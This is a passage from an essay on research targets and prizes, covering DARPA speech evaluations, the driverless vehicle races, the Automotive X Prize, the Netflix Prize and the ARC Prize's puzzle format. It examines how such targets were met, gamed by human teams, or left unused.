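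The result turned out to be a rather good guide to research, though. *Dynamic Programming Search for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Ney and Ortmanns, 1999) reports that around 1980 a number of experts expected progress to come from abandoning "primitive techniques" such as statistical pattern recognition and beam search. The speech scientist Dennis Klatt disagreed, writing in a review of the ARPA project that searching a graph of expected sounds might look naive but could work very well if the graph contained the right phonetic detail. Ney and Ortmanns judged that two decades of experience had proved him right.

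Their own tests used a vocabulary of 64,000 words and, instead of a fixed grammar, a statistical model of which words tend to follow which. Researchers measure the difficulty of such a task by its perplexity, a later version of the branching factor that gives more weight to likely words. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 100 to each word that comes next, the perplexity is 100. With a perplexity of 172, not far from HWIM's branching factor, their system got about 12 per cent of words wrong. In one configuration with a simpler language model, the beam held an average of 7,900 possibilities out of a possible 120 billion.

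Harpy deserves only part of the credit for this, because the later systems combined its kind of search with probabilities, which Harpy's designers had left out. Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*, describes the design as a network like that of Dragon, an earlier Carnegie Mellon system, but without Dragon's probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Dragon, which ARPA also funded, searched every route and was slow, but it was more accurate than its predecessor, Hearsay-I. It got 51 per cent of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, against Hearsay-I's 69 per cent. IBM, outside the programme, had meanwhile chosen a goal that relied little on restricted grammars, and the National Research Council credits its group with an enormous contribution to statistical language modelling. ARPA's target steered its laboratories towards fast search in a small language and allowed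 them to avoid the larger language that others worked on.

### Shared data and repeated tests

DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance, and the National Bureau of Standards (later the National Institute of Standards and Technology) helped to run annual tests on common material. Laboratories developed their systems on shared recordings but did not see the test sentences beforehand. For an early common task, requests to a naval-style resource database, researchers also developed standard language models for evaluation, so that two systems could be tested with the same choice of next words, a variable the 1971 target had omitted.

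Wayne's *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, the agency's own summary, says the research emphasised objective performance evaluation. Groups that DARPA did not pay, including AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part. Repeating the evaluations let the agency set harder tasks as systems improved, and it later revised its target between rounds again in its driverless vehicle races.

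Common tests also steered research. The National Research Council found that every participant quickly adopted the techniques that did best, and that these soon reached commercial products. It added that the tests may have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried, and critics saw the use of such tests as a sign that DARPA cared less about basic research. A laboratory with an unfamiliar idea had to compete each year against rivals who had spent several years refining the standard method.

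The usual score counted correctly transcribed words, which is easier to measure than understanding. At a DARPA workshop in 1989, researchers working on spoken language systems objected that the score neglected the contribution of understanding. They pressed for a test of whether a person could complete a task by speaking to the machine. DARPA's programme later included a shared task in which systems had to interpret spoken questions about air travel.

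## DARPA's driverless vehicle races, 2004-2007: a target rewritten between rounds

In its defence authorisation for 2001, the US Congress set the armed forces a goal of fielding enough unmanned technology that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". They missed it by a wide margin, and soldiers still drove the Army's combat vehicles in 2015. In 2009 the Pentagon had cancelled Future Combat Systems, the Army programme meant to supply many of the robots.

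The goal had more effect on research. DARPA (2006), reporting to Congress, cited it as a reason for using a new power to award prizes to promote work on driverless vehicles. By 2002, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*, more than a decade of military funding had produced only a few slow and clumsy prototypes. DARPA's target was stricter than the goal because it required vehicles to drive themselves. Congress had asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", which could include a vehicle that a soldier steers from a distance.

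| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | 132 miles of the Mojave Desert | 53 miles of streets in Victorville, California |
| Prizes | $1 million | $2 million | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Best entry | Carnegie Mellon, about 7 miles | Stanford, 6 hours 53 minutes | Carnegie Mellon |

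The desert races had a ten-hour limit. Route Fifty's *Online Extra* (2004) described a Hummer with a giant fin welded on top guiding itself gracefully round the first curves of the 2004 race. The Hummer, Carnegie Mellon's entry, later took a hairpin bend too fast. Another vehicle hit a fence, one went into reverse after meeting some sagebrush, and several never moved. DARPA still counted the race as a success because more than 100 teams applied, when it had expected perhaps half a dozen. That is reasonable if the purpose was to attract researchers, but the *DARPA Grand Challenge 2005 Technical Paper* (2005) by Team Overbot, which had withdrawn in 2004, called the race "an embarrassing debacle".

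Nineteen months later, all but one of the starters beat the 2004 distance record. Stanford's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen, won by finishing about 11 minutes ahead of the faster of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles, and a team from Louisiana came fourth. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, completed the course in almost 13 hours of driving, which was over the time limit.

### What the route file removed

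Two hours before the 2005 start, DARPA gave each team a file describing the course, so no vehicle had to work out the route. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that the file listed 2,935 waypoints by latitude and longitude, with a speed limit for each stretch and the width of the corridor the vehicle had to stay in, which ranged from 3 to 30 metres. The waypoints were about 70 metres apart on average, and closer in bends.

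The vehicles also met no moving traffic. When a faster robot caught a slower one, officials paused the slower one so the other could drive around it as a stationary obstacle. Teams didn't need an exotic vehicle either, since DARPA had announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could handle the terrain. In 2004 vehicles may have relied even more on the waypoint file. According to Overbot, members of Team DAD, one of the more successful entrants that year, admitted privately that their vehicle had simply followed the line between waypoints as precisely as it could.

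The remaining task, finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed, was still hard. A vehicle travelling at speed *v* and braking at a steady rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Overbot's engineers assumed a cautious *a* of a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a vehicle needs about 25 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 65 metres from 40 mph, which DARPA allowed on a dry lake bed. Stanley's lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, reached only about 25 metres ahead.

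Stanford's software learned the colour and texture of ground that the lasers had just found to be smooth, then looked for similar ground further ahead in the camera image. It updated this model eight times a second, so it could adapt when gravel gave way to sand. Overbot's engineers chose to limit their vehicle's speed to what its lidar range allowed, and it did not get through the qualifying rounds. The time limit and the prize for the fastest finisher steered teams towards detecting terrain further ahead.

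### Two hours of editing

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team had people study the route to make up for the robot's limited view ahead. For the 2004 race, the team assembled a map of about 50,000 square miles around the expected course. *High Speed Navigation of Unrehearsed Terrain*, the team's report on that race, describes how an automatic planner and a group of human experts used the map to prepare a safe path. They had only the two hours between receiving the route file and the start of the race to do this for the actual course.

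The team did the same in 2005. Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues (2005) explain in *Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* that good drivers choose their line through a bend and slow down for rough ground, and that robots could not yet do this without preplanning. So the team drew the path in more detail than DARPA's file and set the speeds in advance. The team's two vehicles then drove their prepared routes, using sensors to follow the trail and avoid obstacles.

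This was arguably gaming. The contest was about unrehearsed terrain, and DARPA had tried to prevent rehearsal by closing the area to teams from late July and keeping the exact route secret. A person who marks a stretch of track as rough is doing part of the robot's job. However, the rules required full autonomy during the event and did not forbid preparation beforehand. A military supply convoy, which DARPA said the course represented, would also normally set out with a planned route.

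The Red Team had already used this method in 2004, and DARPA gave teams the same two hours the next year, which is the best evidence that DARPA would accept it. By the definition used here, that makes it good engineering and not gaming. It was narrow in one respect, because the editors' work on one route was of little use on another. Stanford's team also relied on human judgement, but at an earlier stage. Stanley's software had learned from a human driver how much to slow down on rough ground, and could apply this to any road.

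The editing makes the results harder to interpret. Two of the four vehicles that beat the time limit had human help reading the terrain, and the finishing times do not show how much that help mattered. Overbot's engineers thought the editing had achieved little in 2004, when the Red Team's vehicle crashed three times in eight miles. A sponsor who wanted to measure the robot alone could have handed over the file at the starting line.

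### Traffic, intersections and parking

In its March 2006 report, DARPA conceded that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", and that future missions would need vehicles that could work close to people in places such as cities. That spring it announced a new target that addressed part of that gap. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how the new conditions shaped Boss, Carnegie Mellon's winning Chevrolet.

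| New condition in 2007 | What the team built for it |
|---|---|
| Other moving vehicles | Software to track them, and a planner that checked each possible path for collisions with them |
| Intersections, under California's driving rules | A program to decide whose turn it was, and swivelling sensors above the front doors to look along side roads |
| A network of streets, some of them blocked | A route planner that compared the time each route would take, including any U-turns |
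| Parking areas without lanes | A second path planner that searched over position, heading and whether to drive forwards or in reverse |

The route planner restored a task that the 2005 file had removed. Detailed editing before the race also became less useful, because nobody could mark where other cars would be. The change in the target also affected the choice of sensors. The team relied mainly on lidar and radar because it thought measuring the distance and speed of other vehicles directly mattered more than the richer pictures from cameras.

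DARPA made one thing easier by capping speed at 30 mph. It also left out pedestrians and traffic lights, so even winning the 2007 race did not show that a vehicle could drive through a real city.

### The case for revising a target in rounds

Holding a contest in rounds helps entrants find out what it really tests. Before the first race, the Carnegie Mellon report *High performance robotic traverse of desert terrain* set out a design for crossing 250 miles at more than 30 mph. Overbot's engineers chose a six-wheel-drive vehicle because they worried about sand dunes and mud. The course turned out to be shorter and mostly on dirt roads.

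A used test can become practice material. In December 2004 Stanley drove the first 8.5 miles of the 2004 course, further than any vehicle had gone in the race. By July 2005 it could cover nearly all of that course, though with six failures that would each have ended a real race. A win on the same route would have shown much less than a win on an unfamiliar one. DARPA therefore needed a new secret course for each race, to serve as a hidden test set.

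Rounds also let a sponsor change the target fairly. *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government* (Kay 2011), a study of three aerospace and defence prizes, recommends keeping the rules fixed during a competition but redesigning the challenge between competitions. Unlike the Board of Longitude with Harrison, DARPA awarded Stanford the full $2 million the day after the desert race and put its new demands into the next contest.

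This approach is expensive. The 2005 race cost DARPA $7.8 million on top of the prize and required more than 200 staff in the last fortnight. DARPA had $24 million for the 2007 race and spent half of it on seed funding of up to $1 million each for 11 teams, which made the contest partly a grant programme. Repeating the contest may also favour experienced teams, as Stanford and Carnegie Mellon took the first two places in both 2005 and 2007.

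DARPA still ran its later challenges in rounds. DARPA (2014) reported that it had planned its Robotics Challenge as three events so that teams could apply what they learned, and that strong results in the second had encouraged it to make the final harder. Its AI Cyber Challenge also had a semi-final and a final. But revising a target between rounds fixes only the problems the sponsor chooses to address. None of the vehicle races tested what a robot would cost to buy and maintain, or whether it could survive an enemy attack, and an army would need to know both before replacing a third of its combat vehicles.

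### Why teams entered

Kay drew on documents, questionnaires and interviews with participants, experts and prize managers. He studied the DARPA races, a contest for rocket-powered lunar landers and the Ansari X Prize, which offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a reusable crewed spacecraft to 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. Scaled Composites won it in 2004 after spending about $30 million. Kay concluded that money was only part of the attraction, and that the chance to learn, build a reputation or open up a market may have been the main attraction for unconventional entrants. DARPA's managers even considered offering no cash.

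Overbot's members reached a similar but more cynical conclusion in their paper. They argued that for teams whose members already did government-funded robotics research, the race was a sales expense that paid off even if they lost, while everyone else had to wait for a market that might be decades away. After reaching that conclusion, Overbot's members spent half as much on the second race as on the first.

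Kay found that vaguely worded challenges encourage a wider range of designs, while detailed specifications focus the work and make the results more predictable. The X Prize left the technology open, and the winner, Scaled Composites, developed a spacecraft with a novel pivoting wing. But the rules also required room for two passengers as well as the pilot, because the sponsor hoped for space tourism, and Scaled Composites later signed a $250 million contract with Virgin Galactic for a fleet of tourist craft. However, only three of the 26 X Prize teams carried out any kind of test flight, and only one attempted to win.

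Kay chose prizes that people already regarded as successes, and much of his evidence on the DARPA races comes from one of the races' managers. His study is therefore better evidence of sponsors' beliefs about what attracted teams than of how much research the prizes caused.

### Lidar, maps and founders

The races' clearest technical legacy is a multi-beam lidar. Most teams in 2005 used lidars that scanned a single line, which Overbot's engineers compared to viewing the world through a narrow slit. Team DAD, led by the brothers who ran the audio company Velodyne, built a rotating unit with 64 lasers that scanned all the way round the vehicle. The team came only twelfth, after 26 miles, but Velodyne turned the device into a product, and Boss carried one when it won in 2007. In their paper, Overbot's engineers mention earlier multi-beam prototypes that never reached volume production because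 nobody was buying, so the races probably helped mainly by supplying some customers.

The eligibility rules also limited which sensors teams could use. Overbot's engineers had seen a promising lidar with no moving parts, but could not use it because it was a government-funded invention that had not been available to every team when the contest opened. They were sure that this type was the future and that rotating optics were "a dead end", but the winning car two years later had a rotating lidar on its roof.

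The races' influence on mapping is harder to establish. Many driverless taxis now rely on detailed maps made in advance, as the Red Team did in 2004. But that same race led Overbot's engineers to stop carrying a road map, and Stanford won the next race without hand-edited routes like the Red Team's.

Ten years after the first race, DARPA (2014) credited it with leading to new technologies and reviving interest in prizes. The usual evidence for a wider effect is the participants' later careers. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009, and Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon later ran it before co-founding the company Aurora. Bryan Salesky and Dave Ferguson, two of Urmson's co-authors on the Boss paper, co-founded Argo AI and Nuro respectively.

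The races gave these engineers a shared problem and a public record of who could solve it. But several were already established roboticists, and Carnegie Mellon had helped to demonstrate automated driving on a San Diego freeway in 1997. That demonstration went well, but the government stopped funding the programme a year later. After 2007, Google paid for years of further work by the engineers, which DARPA's rules had not provided for.

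## The 100-mile-per-gallon car and the Netflix Prize: targets met by work that was little used

The robots that won DARPA's races needed years of further investment before their successors could carry passengers. The winning entries in two other American prizes of the same period also needed further investment, but mostly did not get it. The Progressive Automotive X Prize (2007-2010) offered $10 million for cars that could travel 100 miles on a gallon of petrol or the energy equivalent. The Netflix Prize (2006-2009) offered $1 million for software that predicted customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than the company's own. Entrants met both targets and the sponsors paid in full, but none of the winning cars became a mass-market product, and Netflix never put the winning software into service.

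### A hundred miles on a gallon's worth of energy

The X Prize Foundation, which had also run the Ansari prize for spaceflight, hoped for efficient mainstream vehicles "that people want to buy", according to WardsAuto's *X Prize Foundation finalizing rules for high mileage competition*. It measured efficiency in miles per gallon equivalent (MPGe), the number of miles a vehicle travels on the energy in one US gallon of petrol, about 33.7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). An electric car that uses 33.7 kWh to travel 100 miles therefore scores 100 MPGe.

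MPGe counts the energy in the electricity a car uses but not the fuel that a power station burned to produce it. The rules therefore set a separate limit of 200 grams of greenhouse gases per mile, including emissions from producing the fuel or electricity. At 100 MPGe, an electric car uses 0.337 kWh per mile, so it met the limit only if producing its electricity emitted less than about 590 grams of greenhouse gases per kWh.

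The foundation's chairman, Diamandis, described the classes to Congress in *Remarks before the Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming* (2010). Illuminati Motor Works, one of the competing teams, published the tests for the finals in *X Prize Competition Tests*.

| | Mainstream class | Alternative class |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Four or more | Two or more |
| Wheels | Four or more | Any number |
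| Range | 200 miles | 100 miles |
| 0 to 60 mph | 15 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Braking from 60 mph | 170 feet | 170 feet |
| Prize | $5 million | $2.5 million each for side-by-side and tandem seating |

The cars also had to swerve from lane to lane at 45 mph without touching a cone. Under the rules, cars were to meet key federal safety standards, but none of the five final events was a crash test. Insurance Journal's *Progressive Insurance Sponsors $10M X-Prize for Fuel Efficient Vehicle* (March 2008) reported that mainstream cars would have to reach 60 mph in under 12 seconds and that finalists would race across the country. At least one condition became easier after the launch, since the finals took place on a two-mile oval instead.

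Finally, each team needed a business plan for building at least 10,000 cars a year by the end of 2014, at a price in line with similar cars made at that volume. This condition came closest to the foundation's purpose, but the judges could not test it on a track.

### The advantage of weighing very little

The efficiency test covered 136 miles and included about 117 stops. At 100 MPGe, a car could use 1.36 gallons' worth of energy, or 46 kWh. Suppose that a petrol engine delivers a quarter of this, or 11.5 kWh, to the wheels, that the tyres resist with a force of 1 per cent of the car's weight, and that the car accelerates back to 30 mph after each stop.

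| Energy needed at the wheels | 1,500 kg car | 450 kg car |
|---|---|---|
| Regaining speed after stops | 4.4 kWh | 1.3 kWh |
| Tyre resistance | 8.9 kWh | 2.7 kWh |
| Left over for air resistance | None (1.8 kWh short) | 7.5 kWh |

An ordinary car would exceed its allowance even without air resistance. The mainstream winner, the Very Light Car from a Virginia company called Edison2, weighed less than 1,000 pounds (450 kg), according to Green Car Reports' *Edison2 unveils next iteration of Very Light Car*. It had four seats, a streamlined body and a single-cylinder motorcycle engine that ran mostly on ethanol. The Henry Ford museum now displays the car, and its entry, *2010 Edison2 Concept Car*, lists the efficiency as 102.5 miles per gallon, though XPRIZE now lists 113.

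Edison2's members were mostly racers and former racers. *Very Light Car Alternative Prize Entrant*, a profile of the team, quotes them as saying they chose a combustion engine because they "read the rules carefully and want to win". Electric motors waste much less energy than engines and can recover some energy when braking, but the mainstream class required a range of 200 miles, which takes 67 kWh at 100 MPGe. Batteries of the time weighed very roughly 10 kg per kWh, so the battery alone would have weighed about 1.5 times as much as Edison2's whole car.

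The alternative prizes required a range of only 100 miles, and electric vehicles won both. Li-ion Motors of North Carolina won the side-by-side category with the Wave II, which achieved 182 MPGe in track testing, according to The White House's *Automotive X Prize Embodies Administration's Focus on Innovation* (2010). The Swiss firm Peraves won the tandem category with the E-Tracer, an enclosed electric motorcycle. XPRIZE credits one winning team, which by elimination must be Peraves, with 205.3 MPGe. Neither team gained anything in the contest by going so far past 100 MPGe, because the tie-breaker between qualifying cars in a category was the time they took to cover 100 miles.

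Making a car lighter is a legitimate way to save fuel, so nobody was gaming the target. But much of a normal car's weight protects its occupants or makes them comfortable, and the tests measured little of that. Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE* reports that Edison2 was the only mainstream team to reach the final round. After Edison2 won, its founder, Oliver Kuttner, planned to improve the fuel efficiency first and then add front and rear bumpers and a door that was easier to operate. Edison2's Very Light Car was a narrow solution by the definitions used for Feynman's motor.

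That December, Nissan began selling the Leaf, an electric hatchback weighing about 1,500 kg. The US government, using a different test, rated it at 99 MPGe with a range of 73 miles. People bought it even though its range was too short to meet the requirement in either class.

### Ten thousand cars a year

Scientific American's *Automotive X PRIZE winners take a victory lap through New York City*, published just after the awards, reports the winners' plans. Li-ion intended to start producing 39,000 Wave IIs that December, at just under $40,000 each. Peraves expected the E-Tracer to cost about $100,000 and hoped to sell at least 100 a year, one per cent of the volume in the rules. Edison2's timing depended on how much money it could raise. It was still unveiling prototypes in 2013, and company text attached to Newswise's *Edison2 to unveil new Very Light Car architecture at The Henry Ford*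 (2013) gives 2024 as the planned start of production. The foundation had paid for production plans, and teams did not have to return the money if their plans proved too optimistic.

Murray and colleagues observed the contest as it ran, interviewed and surveyed those involved, and compared their findings with economic theory, in which the sponsor can describe the solution it wants. According to Challenge Works' summary of the study, the designers in practice had to balance a measurable criterion, 100 MPGe, with consumer appeal and ease of manufacture, which they could not measure, and they kept revising the specifications.

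Theorists also treat the cash as the whole reward, but these teams kept their patents and also entered for publicity, new markets and fun. Many told the researchers that winning was not a significant motive. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) reports that the 111 teams together spent far more than the prize money, and that three teams each spent more than they could have won. The study's other main finding was that theorists had overlooked how hard and expensive it is to run a prize.

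Fiona Murray, who led the research, told MIT News that prizes suit energy because customers don't really value a super-efficient vehicle and carbon emissions mostly carry no price. That is a good reason to offer a prize, since the market won't pay for the work, but it also means that people may not buy the result. Galasso and colleagues' combination of cash and patents relies on customers to reward the qualities that the sponsor cannot measure. Car buyers did care about those qualities, but they cared too little about fuel efficiency, which the prize measured, to buy a strange car for it. In a 2012 paper summarised by Challenge Works, the economist Heidi Williams argues that sponsors should aim for products that people can use at scale rather than demonstrations, for instance by tying payment to adoption.

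Burstein and Murray (2016), in *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory*, used the car contest to study how sponsors govern prizes, and had already summarised the difficulties on the law blog Balkinization. The foundation needed advice from car engineers, environmental scientists and safety experts to write its rules, but in a small field such experts may be potential competitors. Technical progress then made some rules obsolete and some entrants hard to compare. The organisers began with one class and one race and ended with two divisions and two extra races. Competitors complained that the target kept changing, and worried that the organisers were more flexible with some teams than with others.

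Burstein and Murray recommend making decisions in stages, involving entrants openly and providing a proper way to settle disputes. Harrison had to appeal to the King, whereas patent applicants can go to court. The recommendations are good ways to keep entrants' trust, but a better-run contest with the same target would probably not have led to many more car sales.

### Ten per cent off the error

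In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post and used a system called Cinematch to recommend them. Amatriain (2013), writing from inside the company in *Big & Personal*, explains that Netflix wanted better recommendations but had to find "a proxy question that was easier to evaluate", and chose to ask how accurately an algorithm could predict the number of stars, from one to five, that a customer would give a film.

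The measure was root mean squared error (RMSE), which gives large errors extra weight by squaring each error. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a customer will give three films 4, 3 and 2 stars, and the customer gives them 5, 3 and 4. The errors are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares average 1.67, and the square root of that is 1.29. If each prediction had been off by one star, the total error would have been the same, but the RMSE would have been 1.

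A low RMSE does not guarantee a good recommendation. If a customer would give film A five stars and film B four, an algorithm that predicts 4.4 for A and 4.5 for B has an RMSE of 0.55 but recommends the wrong film. An algorithm that predicts 4 for A and 3 for B recommends the right film, even though its RMSE is 1, nearly twice as high.

Netflix (2006) gave entrants more than 100 million ratings by over 480,000 customers and held back another 2.8 million for scoring. On the half of these that decided the prize, Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525, so a 10 per cent improvement meant 0.8572 or less. The winners reached 0.8567. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012) calculates that predicting each film's average rating gives an RMSE of 1.0540 on the other half, where Cinematch scored 0.9514. Netflix was therefore asking entrants to improve on Cinematch by about as much as its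 own engineers had improved on a simple average.

### The secret half

Netflix divided the 2.8 million held-back ratings at random into a "quiz" set and a "test" set, and did not reveal which ratings were in which set. Teams submitted predictions for all the ratings. A public leaderboard showed each team's score on the quiz set, but only the score on the test set counted towards the prize.

Suppose a team submits a hundred slightly different versions of an algorithm, all equally good. One will do best on the quiz set by luck, and the team can climb the leaderboard by keeping it. That luck does not carry over to the test set, so it does not help the team win. Netflix also limited how often teams could submit, at first to once a week and later to once a day. nlathia (2007), in *Netflix*, wondered whether teams were using several names to work out the hidden ratings. The limit was loose, because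 the rules let a person belong to more than one team.

The split between the quiz and test sets seems to have worked very well. The winning entry's RMSE was 0.8554 on the quiz set and 0.8567 on the test set, a gap of 0.0013. Cinematch had a gap of 0.0011 without any tuning to the leaderboard, so the test set was a little harder. Nearly three years of public feedback apparently inflated the winners' quiz result by only 0.0002 or 0.0003.

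The separate test set mattered because the finish of the Netflix Prize was extremely close. In *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, Sill (2010) describes the finish from the losing side. His team, a coalition of about 30 people called The Ensemble, finished first on the leaderboard with a score of 0.8553. On the test set it tied with BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, which won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier. The target was about as well protected against fitting to known items as a sponsor could make it, but it measured only the accuracy of predicted ratings.

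### Two models out of 107

Entrants soon found that blending many models lowered the RMSE most. Sill's favourite example was a model that used only the day of the week, since customers gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays. It was a terrible predictor on its own but improved a blend in which no other model took account of the day. The Ensemble's best entry was "a blend of blends of blends of blends", and Sill worried that if the team won, it might not be able to reconstruct what it had done.

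Teams had the same reason to merge. Bell (2009), in *The Million Dollar Programming Prize*, recalls two pairs of rivals merging in quick succession near the end of one round. Sill's earlier team offered newcomers a share of the million-dollar prize worth nearly $7,000 for each 0.0001 reduction in RMSE.

| Entry | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation alone | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
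| Matrix factorisation and a Boltzmann machine | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| 107-part blend, Progress Prize, 2007 | 0.8712 | 8.4% |
| Blend of hundreds of models, Grand Prize, 2009 | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Matrix factorisation describes each customer and each film by a list of numbers, which a computer adjusts until they reproduce the known ratings. The method predicts a rating by multiplying each of the customer's numbers by the matching number for the film and adding up the results. One number might turn out to measure how much a film resembles a teen comedy, and the customer's matching number how much they like such films. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, tended to make different mistakes, so the two methods worked better together.

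Both models were part of the blend that won the first annual Progress Prize, worth $50,000, after more than 2,000 hours of work. Netflix adopted only these two models from the blend. Amatriain reports that its engineers had to adapt them to handle more than 5 billion ratings, up from the contest's 100 million, and to take in new ratings as customers added them. They were still running in 2013. Netflix also evaluated some of the new methods in the 2009 winner but decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering effort. Posts such as FlowingData's *Why $1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* (2012) brought that decision to a wide audience.

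Going by the figures in the table, two models achieved about three-quarters of the final improvement. The remaining quarter took another two years and hundreds more models. Some of it may have been close to the limit of what anyone could predict, because people rate films inconsistently. Amatriain points out that this limit was fairly near the prize threshold.

The target did not penalize complexity, and the judges only had to check that the submitted code could plausibly have produced the predictions. The rules did not require a solution to be "practicable and useful", as the Longitude Act had, or limit computing time or the number of models. A limit might not have reduced accuracy much, because one of the winning groups later built a single model that scored 0.8713, practically equal to the 107-part blend.

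Sill is more positive, reporting that Netflix adopted many of the winning techniques and saw customer loyalty increase. The accounts may partly describe the same thing, since matrix factorisation absorbed many of the contest's ideas, but Amatriain was in a better position to know which techniques Netflix was using.

### From posting DVDs to streaming

Netflix started streaming films in January 2007, three months into a contest that it had promised to keep open for at least five years unless somebody won sooner. When it sent out DVDs, a star rating was its main evidence that a customer had watched a film. With streaming, it could see what people watched, when and on what device, and what they ignored. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes a typical member who loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The task was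 now to show this person, within one or two screens, something they would start watching immediately.

Predicted ratings were of some use in helping people choose what to watch, and Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, both Netflix executives, confirm that algorithms from the contest still produced them in 2015. But the company had found much better ways to help people choose than using predicted ratings alone. It combined them with popularity, recent trends and viewing history, and tested changes on groups of members to see who kept watching and who cancelled.

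Such a test would have been hard to build into the prize. Old ratings show what customers thought of films they had already chosen, so entrants could not use them to find out how customers would have responded to different suggestions. Netflix could have let the best teams run trials on real customers, at considerable expense. It could more easily have paid for several smaller rounds and reconsidered the measure between them, as DARPA did with its vehicle races. Netflix did award the Progress Prizes in rounds, but it required a lower RMSE each time.

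### Subscribers who had not entered

Before releasing the ratings, Netflix replaced customers' names with random numbers and altered some of the ratings and dates. It said in the rules that these changes did not significantly affect Cinematch's accuracy. The changes also did little to protect customers' privacy, which mattered because a list of films can suggest a person's politics, religion or sexuality. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas showed in 2008 that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, and their dates to within two weeks, could pick out that subscriber's record 99 per cent of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They compared the data with a few dozen public profiles on the film website IMDb and identified two people with high confidence.

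Netflix nevertheless announced a sequel in 2009, with data that would include customers' ages, sexes and postcodes. Subscribers sued that December. One of them, a mother who had not come out as a lesbian, feared that the released ratings could reveal her sexuality. The Federal Trade Commission also raised concerns, and in March 2010 Netflix settled the case and cancelled the sequel.

The harm came from the data that made the contest possible, so no accuracy measure would have prevented it. No entrant had done anything wrong, and the people at risk had not entered and could not win anything. Netflix could have had outside researchers try to identify customers before it published the file, or it could have kept the data on its own computers and let teams send in their programs.

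### The case for both prizes

Diamandis told Congress that the car contest had nine major achievements. He was speaking on the day of the awards, as chairman of the organisation that ran it, so his list is mostly hopes. There is better evidence that the prize drew people in. In a thesis on the contest, *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation*, Campbell found that 35 per cent of the teams had not existed before it. One entrant, Aptera, told the organisers that it had done a year's development in three months. Diamandis also listed the promotion of MPGe as a standard. The US government now prints MPGe on the window stickers of electric cars, though it is hard to know how much the prize contributed to that.

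XPRIZE's current claim that the contest accelerated advances in battery technology is more doubtful. Zemo Partnership's *Ultra-light vehicle maker wins top Automotive X Prize award* (2010) reported that half the purse went to a car whose makers had avoided batteries because of their weight.

The Netflix Prize is easier to defend. Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, considered it more than worth the money, according to Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009), and a million dollars seems a reasonable price for two working models. Netflix also made winners publish their methods, whereas the car teams had good commercial reasons to keep theirs private. Sill learned the field partly by rebuilding the 2007 winning entry from its paper. An independent programmer who called himself Simon Funk explained his version of matrix factorisation on his website without being asked, and it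 became the contest's leading technique. The two Canadians in the winning coalition had no formal training in machine learning and worked on the problem in their spare time.

At Caltech, Yaser Abu-Mostafa set the Netflix Prize as a class project. He graded each team on how much its algorithm improved the class's combined algorithm, which gave students a reason to try unfashionable methods. The first class improved on Netflix's Cinematch by about 6 per cent. When he taught the course again after the contest had ended, one student achieved 6.1 per cent.

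## Public AI capability goals: the ARC Prize and the promise of an automated researcher

Netflix offered its prize for improving something it already had. The ARC Prize, an annual contest that began in 2024, rewards progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do whatever people can. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, devised the original puzzles in 2019 and later founded the prize with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. They made this very vague goal measurable as a percentage score on a hidden test. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has announced equally ambitious goals that have no agreed test.

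### Learning a rule from two examples

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A chess program can beat every human after millions of practice games and still be unable to play draughts. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, allowing for what it already knows and how much practice it has had. ARC Prize still uses this idea, and in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can".

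In the first two versions of the test, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Real puzzles use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. In this small invented example, letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells.

```
  Example 1             Example 2             Test
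  in        out         in        out         in        out
  R R . .   G G . .     Y . . .   . . . .     . . O O   ?
  R R . .   G G . .     . . B B   . . Y Y     . . O .
  . . . G   . . . .     . . B .   . . Y .     P . O .
  . . . .   . . . .     . . . .   . . . .     . . . .
```

Both examples fit the rule that the larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which then disappears. The first example alone could also suggest that red always turns green, or that the top-left shape takes the other shape's colour. Neither idea works for the second example, which has no red and whose top-left shape disappears. The answer is therefore the orange shape redrawn in pink (P), with the single pink cell gone. A grid with one wrong cell scores zero.

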